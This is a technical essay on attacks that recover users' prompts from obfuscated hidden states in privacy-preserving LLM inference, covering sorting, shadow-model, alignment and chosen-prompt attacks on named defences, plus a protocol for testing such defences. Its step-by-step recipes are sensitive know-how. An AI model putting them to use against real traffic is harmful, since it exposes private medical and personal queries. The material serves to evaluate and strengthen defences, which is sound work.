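### Sorting undoes a shuffle

STIP and two related schemes, PermLLM and Centaur, show the server hidden states in shuffled order. Their designers argue that nobody could try all the orders. A state of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with 13,020 digits.

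Thomas and colleagues showed that the attacker can identify a token without finding the order in which its state was shuffled. Suppose the state for "lithium" is (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and the server receives (0.7, 0.3, −1.2). Sorted from smallest to largest, both are (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). A state with 4,096 numbers has 4,096! possible orders, but they all give the same sorted list. The attacker therefore only has to tell the candidates' sorted lists apart, and there is about one per vocabulary entry.

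Their hardest case follows PermLLM, which reorders the numbers in each token's state differently and then shuffles the tokens. The attack extends the vocabulary-matching search.

1. Sort the numbers in every state the server received.
2. Run each candidate for the first token through the model, sort the resulting state, and compare it with all the received states.
3. Only one received state depends on a single token, the first. When a candidate matches it, keep the token and cross the state off.
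4. Append a candidate for the second token, compare with the states that remain, and continue until none is left.

The extra comparisons add little computation because the attacker still runs the model only once per candidate. In tests on 1,000 prompts at each of six layers, the attack perfectly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of the prompts from Gemma-2-2B and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B. When only the token order was secret, it recovered essentially all of the prompts.

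The STIP and Centaur papers also cite a theorem about *distance correlation*, a measure of statistical dependence, as proof that inversion is hard. The theorem implies that a randomly transformed and shuffled vector depends no more on the original, on average, than a single random weighted sum of the original's numbers does. But one such sum can be enough for inversion, because a 32-bit number can take about four billion values and the attacker has to separate only some 128,000 candidates. Thomas and colleagues prove that vectors which are far apart usually stay apart under such a sum.

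The two schemes keep the embedding table from the server, but an attacker may still be able to compute candidates. In many models, the table is the same matrix as the output layer, and the server holds a shuffled copy of that layer. An operator can also build a table of input vectors by watching repeated requests.

### Practising on other keys

ObfusLM changes the numbers themselves, so sorting does not help. Instead, the attacker can train an inverter on *shadow models*, copies of the defended system that the attacker sets up with random keys. The attacker knows the text behind every hidden state these copies produce and hopes that the inverter will also work for the victim's key.

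An ordinary inverter trained on one shadow model transfers badly to the victim. InvBERT, trained this way, recovered 26.2% of the tokens in film reviews processed by RoBERTa, a small language model, under ObfusLM. It learned tight boundaries around the shadow states of each word, and the victim's states fell outside them. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) raised recovery to 73.5% by also using the victim's unlabelled states.

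1. Set up seven shadow models with different random keys and run public text through them to get labelled states.
2. Train the inverter on these pairs. Seven keys make it harder for the inverter to rely on the peculiarities of one.
3. Take the victim's states for a prompt and make two damaged copies, one with a few positions blanked out and one with many.
4. Let a second inverter, the teacher, predict tokens from the lightly damaged copy. Train the first, the student, to give the same probabilities from the heavily damaged one, counting only the teacher's likeliest tokens.
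5. Alternate between steps 2 and 4, changing the share of unlabelled training on a fixed schedule.

The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, which keeps the targets from shifting abruptly. Step 4 needs no correct answers. The student has to use the neighbouring states to fill in a blanked position, so it learns how the victim's states fit together as language.

Blanking out positions improved recovery the most, from 37.7% to 70.2%, when added to seven shadow models and a standard method for learning from unlabelled data. Using the teacher's probabilities instead of its single best guess raised recovery further, to 73.5%. A version with only one shadow model still recovered more than 60%.

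The table compares DeepInvert with the best earlier attack on ObfusLM. Utility is classification accuracy for the film reviews and, for the medical questions, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Model and text | Best earlier attack | DeepInvert | Utility, no defence | Utility, ObfusLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 28.1% | 61.9% | 92.7% | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 26.2% | 73.5% | 95.4% | 86.4% |
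| Llama3-8B, medical questions | 45.7% | 80.4% | 0.804 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, medical questions | 57.5% | 85.2% | 0.960 | 0.353 |

The two language models lost much of their usefulness and still leaked most of the tokens. Sensitive tokens were only slightly harder to recover than the rest, with 76.9% recovered from Llama3-8B. In one example, a patient's account listed nausea, tremor and anxiety, a pulse of 132 and treatment with fluoxetine. The reconstruction got her age, the emergency department visit and the drug right, but gave a pulse of 110 and changed nausea to diarrhoea and anxiety to depression.

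Huang and colleagues train their attack on the same unlabelled states that they then decode. This suits an operator who stores the traffic and decodes it later, but Huang and colleagues report that the attack also works on prompts outside the training data. For the larger models, training took only 24 to 48 hours on four data-centre GPUs.

Tests on eight other defences showed the attack's limits. Strong noise from the DP-Forward scheme limited recovery from Llama3-8B to 8.4%, though ROUGE-1 fell to 0.023. On sentiment classification, where the answer depends on little of the text, some noise-based defences limited recovery and kept reasonable accuracy.

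### Reading the code as a foreign language

Shadow models require the attacker to know how the defence works. Li and colleagues, who compared one-to-one replacement of embeddings to a Caesar cipher, assume an attacker who has no labelled pairs, no weights and no knowledge of the mechanism. This attacker has only the victim's stream of vectors, the model's tokenizer and a public collection of text.

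The attack, *Proxy Manifold Alignment*, gives each distinct vector a symbol, such as 17 or 301, without using the numbers in the vector. It then treats the stream of symbols as text in an unknown language. The symbols still occur together in the same patterns as the English words they stand for, so the symbol for "lithium" occurs near the symbol for "bipolar" and rarely near the one for "contract".

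1. Train Word2Vec, a program that places words with similar neighbours close together, on the symbols. Train it separately on the public text. This gives two maps of the same vocabulary.
2. Select the most frequent symbols on each map as anchors, and record the distance between every two anchors on the same map.
3. Look for the pairing of anchors that makes the two sets of distances agree best.
4. Compute the rotation that lays one map over the other, and extend the pairing to the whole vocabulary.
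5. Keep only pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, recompute the rotation from them, and repeat.

Suppose that on the public map, "lithium" and "bipolar" are 0.2 apart, "lithium" and "contract" 0.9, and "bipolar" and "contract" 0.8. On the other map, symbols 17 and 301 are 0.2 apart, 17 and 52 are 0.9, and 52 and 301 are 0.8. Only one pairing fits, with 17 as "lithium", 301 as "bipolar" and 52 as "contract". For many anchors, step 3 minimises

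Σ |M_ij − N_uv|² · Γ_iu · Γ_jv,

where M and N hold the distances on the two maps and Γ_iu says how strongly word i is paired with symbol u.

Li and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores above 80 out of 100 against several schemes, including when the public text and the victim's text came from different collections. That is high for an attacker who knows so little, but ROUGE-L counts common words as much as rare ones. This method recovers common words most easily because they supply the anchors. Word2Vec can learn almost nothing about a name that occurs once, so a score of 80 does not show that the operator can read the names.

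The attack also needs a long stream under one key. The operator could not read a single query about Maria Keller, but would have ample material if a hospital sent a year of queries under one deployment key. AloePri falls into the second case if its token replacement stays fixed, because "lithium" then has the same substitute every time. Its published attack results predate Proxy Manifold Alignment, so its figure of under 5% does not cover that method.

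### A prompt that disables the shuffle

KV-Cloak did well against both quotation and a tuned search, but the attackers in those tests had only the victim's cache. An operator can also send their own queries. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used such queries to recover most of the secrets.

KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks of b tokens. For one block it stores

C = SP(VM + A).

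V has one row per token, holding the token's value vector. M is a secret rotation applied to each row. A is zero apart from one marker row, a, which helps the legitimate user undo the scrambling. P puts the rows in a random order, and S is a secret matrix that mixes them. Only P changes from block to block. The designers rely on the b! possible orders of a block's b tokens, about 21 trillion when b is 16.

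1. The operator submits a prompt that repeats one token. In the first layer, the value vector depends only on the token, so all rows of V are identical and reordering them changes nothing. Only the position of the marker still varies, which leaves 16 possible outputs instead of 21 trillion.
2. The operator collects protected blocks until all 16 have appeared. If each is equally likely, this takes about 54 blocks on average.
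3. Subtracting one output from another removes the repeated token. What remains is (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are columns of S. From such differences the operator works out the marker and then the columns of S.
4. The operator can compute the repeated token's original value vector from the public weights. Comparing it with the rotated version gives M, because the software only rotates the numbers in pairs.
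5. The operator undoes S, M and the marker in the victim's blocks, then looks up each row in a table of the value vectors of all vocabulary entries.

Step 3 gives the columns of S in an unknown order, so the operator learns which tokens are in each block but not their sequence. For the example query, the operator would get "Keller", "lithium", "Can", "stop", "Maria", "taking" and the question mark, which together are nearly as revealing as the sentence.

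Yi and colleagues attacked 3,000 real user prompts on models of up to 32 billion parameters and recovered the complete bag of tokens for every block. A language model then put the tokens in order, and on 602 of the prompts the sentence embeddings of the result and the original had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. In another test, the attacker had 100 candidate passwords, card numbers or similar values for each block and identified the right one from the bag alone 97.5% of the time. This test assumes that the right value is already on the attacker's list.

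The attack works only if the operator's query and the victim's pass through the same instance of KV-Cloak, with the same S, M and a. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in practice. When they refreshed the secrets that act on the rows, the operator could no longer apply what it had learned from its own prompts to other requests. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Yi and colleagues suggest encrypting the stored cache instead, which is possible because the server does not compute on a cache while it is stored.

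### Why the remnants survive

Each attack exploits a property that the model needs in order to work. Attention compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, so a rotation that keeps the model's answers exact must preserve those products, and therefore also lengths and distances. The model must handle the word "lithium" correctly in every query, so the word's vector can change only if the weights change too. Weights that do the same job as a public model's weights usually resemble them.

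Frequent key changes keep an attacker from accumulating data under one key. With a new key for every query, the alignment attack would have a few dozen symbols to work with, and a chosen prompt would reveal nothing about the next user's key. A fresh key does not help when a single state is enough to identify its token. The sorting attack works even though each state has its own secret order. Rotating embeddings also leaves their lengths unchanged. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that almost every token's embedding in the public table has a distinct length, so an operator could identify nearly 100% of the tokens by length alone.

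### ConjFormer's defence against its own designers

Yukhimchuk and colleagues close this gap by fine-tuning the model, including its embedding table, on the client before rotating its weights. The client's device keeps the embedding table and the output layer, so the server sees neither the query nor the reply in readable form. The server's operator receives the rotated weights and knows the public ones.

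Their strongest attack looks for the rotation by comparing the two. Each block's query and key matrices carry the shared rotation U on one side and a secret O of their own on the other. Multiplying the two matrices makes O cancel,

(O·K·Uᵀ)ᵀ (O·R·Uᵀ) = U·KᵀR·Uᵀ,

where K and R are the fine-tuned key and query matrices. The attacker then searches for the one U that best turns the public model's products into the observed ones across all blocks. With U, they could rotate the states back and look for the nearest public embeddings.

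The table gives the share of positions at which the right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses, after fine-tuning on medical abstracts.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour search, no rotation | Strongest alignment attack, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing from lengths recovered nothing after fine-tuning. Perplexity stayed between 1.0% below and 0.4% above that of ordinary models with the same fine-tuning.

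The left column shows that the rotation provides only part of the protection. Nearest-neighbour search against a public table would recover almost every token, but private fine-tuning alone reduced recovery to between 17% and 39%. The researchers used a high learning rate to move the weights far from the public ones, and the alignment attacks weakened as fine-tuning went on. A client who wants to use the public model unchanged would get little protection from the rotation.

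Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that known text or long use of one key could allow stronger attacks than theirs. Proxy Manifold Alignment would be a natural attack to try on the Llama version, where a token always has the same rotated embedding. It would be harder on GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding before the rotation, so the rotated embedding of "lithium" changes with its position. They also note that the attention scores of a token on its own form a fingerprint that the rotation leaves unchanged. Further fine-tuning changes the fingerprints, so the operator would have to collect them again.

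### Mixing tokens with a new key for every batch

GELO keeps the key out of the weights. Most of the model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to be shielded from the operator. Only the largest matrix multiplications go to an ordinary graphics processor, which the operator can read. Before each one, the trusted environment multiplies the states by a new random matrix A.

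Suppose a batch has two tokens with the states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the rows of a matrix H. With A = [1, 1; 1, 2], the graphics processor receives

U = AH, with the rows (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 4).

Each row now mixes both tokens. The graphics processor multiplies U by the public weights W and returns AHW, and the protected side applies A⁻¹ to get HW. In tests on Llama-2 7B, the scheme left the most likely next token unchanged every time in 32-bit arithmetic and 98.8% of the time in one of the two 16-bit formats tried. The mixing increased computing time by about 20% to 30%. In a prototype with the two processors on different machines, moving the data took most of the time.

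If A is a rotation, UᵀU = HᵀH, so the operator learns how the numbers in the states vary together. Belikov and Fedotov propose either a general invertible A, which hides this, or a rotation combined with *shield vectors*, which are random extra rows that make up about 5% of the batch and have 4 to 10 times the length of the real ones. The protected side also combines requests from several users and keeps the first few layers and the last to itself. When the traffic contains suspicious repetition, it adds random tokens, which should hinder prompts like the one that defeated KV-Cloak.

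As a stress test, Belikov and Fedotov trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to recover the states from mixed batches. To make the task easier, they gave it complete batches, which a real operator would first have to assemble from the traffic. The network failed when the mixing was strong and included shield vectors. Standard methods for separating mixed signals also failed, even when given some known states, so Belikov and Fedotov did not attempt a full attack from traffic to text.

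A network's failure to learn the inverse of a random matrix is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because an attacker can test guesses without finding the inverse. Since A is invertible, the rows of U and the true states are linear combinations of each other. In the example, 2 · (1, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 4) gives the first state, (1, 0, 2). No combination gives (1, 0, 1), so an attacker could rule out a candidate token that produces that state. With the public weights, the operator could in principle search token by token and keep the candidates whose states are combinations of the rows of U.

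This test is based on algebra rather than an experiment. It works only if the batch has fewer rows than a state has numbers (4,096 for Llama-2 7B). Above that number, practically every candidate passes. Shield vectors add rows but do not remove the true states from the possible combinations. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic would make the test less precise, especially next to long shield vectors, and an experiment would be needed to determine whether enough of the signal remains.

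## How an inversion test should be designed and read

Researchers ran into the same testing problem some years earlier with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs, often images, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many groups proposed defences and showed that standard attacks failed against them, but others then built attacks that worked.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year and circumvented seven. One of these randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers had tried an attack tuned to a few fixed random patterns, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and had dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient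 over fresh random patterns, and accuracy fell to zero.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned such experiences into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a designer should assume the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. They see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it, except to show that it fails even then.

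Most developers adopted the rule, but their tests still missed working attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed such tests. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Running a published inverter on a new defence for hidden states is therefore not enough, because the attack also has to be adapted to that defence.

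### Recorded states can wait for a better attack

A test can show that the attacks someone tried have failed, but the user needs every attack to fail. Carlini and colleagues call this requirement a "negative goal". It is harder to reach for privacy than for image classification, because the owner of a fooled classifier can repair it to stop the old attack, but a user cannot take back states that a server has already recorded.

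An operator can store the perturbed hidden states of a million 100-token queries on a one-terabyte disk, since each query takes up about 0.8 megabytes at 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number. The operator can return to them when better inverters or larger language models appear, as DeepInvert did for ObfusLM.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Replacing a stolen key protects later queries, but the thief can still read everything recorded under the old one. So the key has to stay secret for as long as the text is sensitive, which could be decades for a medical question.

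### A ladder of attackers

A tester can order the attacks by how much the attacker knows about the defence. The table gives seven steps and how to read the result at each.

| Attacker | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search in the public embedding table | Anyone with the table can read the text | Almost nothing follows, since a fixed rotation also defeats this attack |
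| Token-by-token search | The states identify the text, and the attacker needs no training data | The attacker may lack the device's layers or the key, or may be using the wrong distance |
| Quotation request to the server's model | The model can read the text from the states and write it out | The model may copy badly or ignore the instruction |
| Inverter trained on clean states | The defended states still resemble ordinary ones | The inverter has never seen the alteration, so the text may still be there |
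| Inverter trained on defended states | Anyone who can run the client software can read the text | The inverter may need more pairs, a better design or the victim's key |
| Inverter trained under the wrong key | The key adds little protection | An attacker with many keys, or with some of the victim's text, may still succeed |
| Inverter trained under the right key | The text is in the states, and only the key protects it | The states have lost the text, or the inverter is too weak |

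The steps are ordered by the attacker's knowledge, not by the attack's strength, so a tester has to run every step that applies. Bell's attackers ranked the same noise shapes in opposite orders. For token search, the tester should use everything public about the defence, such as a fixed rule or the shape of the noise.

The results with the right key and the wrong key are best interpreted together. If the inverter recovers the text with the right key and fails with the wrong one, the defence works like a cipher, and its safety depends on who holds the key and how long it stays in use. The tester should train the inverter on many wrong keys, as in the shadow-model attack.

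Running the inverter with the right key also checks the test. If the defended model can quote the query but the inverter fails with the right key, the inverter is at fault, because the quotation shows that the words are in the states.

### The protocol

1. Choose a measure of utility that includes a task needing the exact words, and set the strength of each defence so that all the defended models score the same on it.
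2. Use separate texts for training the inverter, tuning it and testing it, and take some of the test texts from another field.
3. Run every attack on undefended states first, and improve it until it recovers nearly all the text.
4. Tune every attack again for each defence.
5. Train the inverter on increasing numbers of state-token pairs and plot recovery against that number.
6. Repeat the test with new keys.
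7. Give the inverter the states of the wrong text and score its output, to see how much it gets by guessing.
8. Report all the attackers' results, and judge the defence by the best one.

**Equal utility.** Any defence can block inversion if it is allowed to ruin the answers, so a comparison of defences has to hold something constant. In *PGPO*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) held embedding similarity constant instead of utility. Their method protects descriptions of films and books in recommender systems by replacing each descriptive term with another before computing the embedding. They adjusted the rival methods until the average cosine similarity between original and altered embeddings was about the same for all, roughly 0.63 for films and 0.65 for books, and then compared the quality of the recommendations.

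This treats cosine similarity as a measure of privacy. Similarity did track the success of the Vec2Text attack on the book data, where exact recovery was 2.3% for the method with a similarity of 0.646 and 4.8% for the one with 0.676. But this is unsurprising because Vec2Text is guided by the distance between embeddings. The relationship would not hold for an attacker who had learned the replacement rule, since a perturbed embedding at a right angle to the original can still be fully readable. Comparing methods at equal utility and measuring recovery directly avoids the need to use similarity as a substitute.

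The utility measure also has to depend on the protected text. With SASRec, one of the recommenders that Lin and colleagues tested, a film the user liked appeared among the ten suggestions 11.1% of the time without any descriptions, and 11.3% with either the original descriptions or PGPO's altered ones. On this measure, a defence that deleted the text would look nearly as good as one that preserved its meaning.

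An inversion test needs an attack that works on undefended text. Without a defence, Lin and colleagues' attacker recovered only 6.4% of the film labels and 9.9% of the book labels exactly. PGPO reduced both figures to about 3%, but an attack that misses over 90% of undefended labels cannot show much about a defence. Bell's inverter recovered nearly all the undefended passages, so it is better for testing defences.

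Carlini and colleagues also recommend building a deliberately broken defence and confirming that the attack defeats it. For hidden states, a fixed, known rotation would be enough. An inverter trained on rotated states should recover almost as much text as one trained on clean states, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with its training.

Settings that look minor can greatly change the result. Seputis and colleagues recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly when Vec2Text kept several candidate texts in each round of correction, but only 59.1% when it kept one. With an inverter trained on 128-token texts, they recovered 4.8% of passages of that length, whereas the original Vec2Text researchers had recovered 60.9% with an inverter trained on 32-token texts.

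Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves. If it does, the attack has not converged and the result is only a lower limit on the leak. The same applies if recovery is still rising at the largest number of training pairs tested. Given Luo and colleagues' estimate of how many pairs GPT-2's vocabulary requires, a failure after 100,000 pairs is very weak evidence that the text cannot be recovered.

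An inversion test should cover several kinds of text, because recovery rates can vary widely between them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained Vec2Text inverters for two commercial embedding models and an open one, and tested them on five kinds of text, all 60 to 80 characters long. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, exact match was 47.4% on health-related instructions, 14.4% on Wikipedia passages and 9.8% on snippets of code. Testing only on code would have underestimated the risk to health-related instructions by a factor of almost five. These figures may also be low, since the attack made at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate text.

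Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input, not the attack with the best average. If two inverters each recover 60 texts out of 100, with 30 in common, an operator who runs both can read 90, provided the operator knows which output to trust. A tester who picks the better output by looking at the true text uses information that a real operator doesn't have. The tester should pick it with a signal that the operator can compute, such as the loss described at the end of this section.

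### What each score measures

The table shows scores for four invented reconstructions of "Can Maria Keller stop taking lithium?" Each word counts as one token, as does the question mark. Token recovery depends on exact position, ROUGE-L depends only on order, and token F1 depends on neither. Exact match is zero for all four.

| Reconstruction | Token recovery | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | What the operator learns |
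|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Peter Novak stop taking insulin? | 57% | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither the name nor the drug |
| Maria Keller stop taking lithium? | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 | Everything |
| lithium taking Keller Maria stop Can? | 29% | 1.00 | 0.43 | Practically everything |
| Is it safe to come off lithium? | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 | The drug and the question |

The first reconstruction has the highest token recovery but reveals the least. The second loses one word at the start, which shifts every later token out of position and reduces token recovery to zero. None of the columns ranks the reconstructions by harm. A tester should therefore score content words separately from stop words, as Cao and colleagues did for OSNIP, and give names, numbers and drugs their own score.

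Semantic similarity is the measure least sensitive to reconstruction errors. Seputis and colleagues reconstructed 32-token and 81-token passages with the same average cosine similarity to the originals, 0.99, although exact match was 94% for the short passages and 8% for the longer ones. Since Vec2Text searches for a text with a similar embedding, a high similarity mainly confirms that the search found one.

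In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors that a language model gives their tokens, stayed between 87 and 98 out of 100 for all the prose, while exact match ranged from 8.1% to 47.4%. BLEU and exact match also ranked the models differently on code, where Mistral's embeddings gave a higher BLEU score than OpenAI's (18.5 against 16.3) but a lower exact match (7.0% against 9.8%).

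Two inverters can have nearly the same average token F1 but differ greatly in how often they recover a text exactly. Seputis and colleagues tested two on 1,000 weak passwords such as "mafia4". The first had a token F1 of 37 and recovered no password exactly, while the second had a token F1 of 36 and recovered 36% exactly. The first evidently recovered fragments of many passwords, and the second recovered some completely and almost nothing of the rest. Only the second inverter's results would be useful to someone trying to log in.

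Exact match depends on the rules for comparing texts. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, which is reasonable for prose, but the same rule would accept a password with the wrong capitals. Exact match can also differ widely between studies with similar BLEU scores. After 20 rounds of correction, Seputis and colleagues got a BLEU score of 83.6 and an exact match of 58.2%, while the original Vec2Text paper reported 83.9 and 40.2%.

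### Guesses that need no hidden states

An inverter also learns which texts are likely. Many health questions begin "What are the symptoms of", and an inverter can write that opening without using any information from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may explain part of their 47.4%. They did not run the inverter on blank or shuffled embeddings, so nobody knows how large that part is.

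As a control, the tester shuffles the hidden states among the test texts, so that the inverter receives the states of one text and is scored against another. If ROUGE-L is 0.35 with the right states and 0.30 with the wrong ones, most of the score comes from guessing. Shuffled states are a better control than blank ones, because the inverter was not trained on blank states and may handle them oddly.

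Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how often two unrelated texts have the same token at a given position. The most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary would make up about 8.8% of a text, and the probability of a match, which is the sum of the squares of all the tokens' shares, would be about 1.3%. Bell's inverter got 1.1% of tokens right against inverse-Fisher noise, which is about what it would get by writing ordinary English unrelated to the prompt.

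### From token errors to whole texts

If errors are independent, an attack with token accuracy p recovers n tokens exactly with probability pⁿ, as in the GPT-2 example in the first section. For 100 tokens, 99% accuracy gives about 37% exact match and 94% gives about 0.2%. At 94% accuracy, a developer could truthfully report that the attack recovered fewer than one text in 400 exactly, even though the operator could understand almost all of the texts from the attack's output.

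Bell's results fit the formula well. On 32-token passages with isotropic noise, token accuracy was 95.3%. The formula then predicts an exact-match rate of 21%, and the measured rate was 22.6%. Without noise, token accuracy was 99.8%, the predicted exact-match rate was 94%, and the measured rate was 94.0%.

The formula for predicting exact match from token accuracy fails when errors cluster. For example, a token-by-token search may recover half the texts perfectly and little of the others. Token accuracy and exact match could then both be near 50%, while the formula would predict an exact match of almost zero. Reporting both numbers shows whether an attack makes a few errors in every text or fails completely on some.

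An inversion test with no successes can only put an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is q, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent trials is (1 − q)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1.5%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but not lower ones. At 1.5%, an operator with a million recorded queries could read about 15,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

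For defences with keys, the number of keys tested matters as well as the number of texts. Suppose a tester tries five random keys with 1,000 texts each and recovers nothing. The 5,000 failures are strong evidence about those five keys, but each key counts as only one trial when estimating the share of weak keys, and the same calculation with five trials gives an upper limit of 45%.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable when the attack often succeeds. Seputis and colleagues found that the original Vec2Text experiments used between 90 and 1,000 texts, depending on the dataset. For an exact-match rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points with 90 texts and three with 1,000.

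All these limits apply only to texts like those in the test. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion. A tester should therefore add texts chosen to cause failures, such as unfamiliar names, long numbers and prompts that repeat one token, like those that defeated KV-Cloak.

### Knowing that a recovery is right without the true text

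An operator who attacks real traffic has no original text to compare a reconstruction with, but can often check it against the hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski do this with a *discrete loss*. After choosing each token, their program feeds it through the model and computes the mean squared difference between the resulting state and the observed one, then sums these differences over the text.

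In a batch of 2,000 prompts on GPT-2 Small, the running total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ when the program recovered the text exactly, because the right tokens reproduce the states to within rounding error. When the program chose a wrong token, the total jumped at that position and kept rising, because the later states were then computed from the wrong text. By the tenth and last token, the totals for exact and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

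The operator therefore knows which texts to trust and where each failure begins, and can go back to that position and test more candidates. The operator can also combine several attacks and keep whichever output passes the check. A tester can compare the same signal with the true text to measure how often an operator would trust a wrong one.

Słowikowski and Majewski had the exact weights and tested no defences. Random noise would make it harder for the check to distinguish the right token from wrong ones. If each number in the state has noise with variance σ², the loss for the right token is about σ² instead of 10⁻¹¹. This loss varies by only about 5% from one draw of the noise to the next, because it is averaged over GPT-2 Small's 768 numbers. A wrong token that adds 20% to the loss would therefore still stand out, while one that adds 2% would not.

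With a secret key, the operator cannot recompute the states to check the recovered text. Fluent output is a poor substitute for that check, because an inverter can produce a convincing sentence about the wrong drug. The fixed markers around chat messages are more useful. If the inverter recovers them correctly, the operator has some evidence that it also works on the words between them, though markers are easier to recognise than names.
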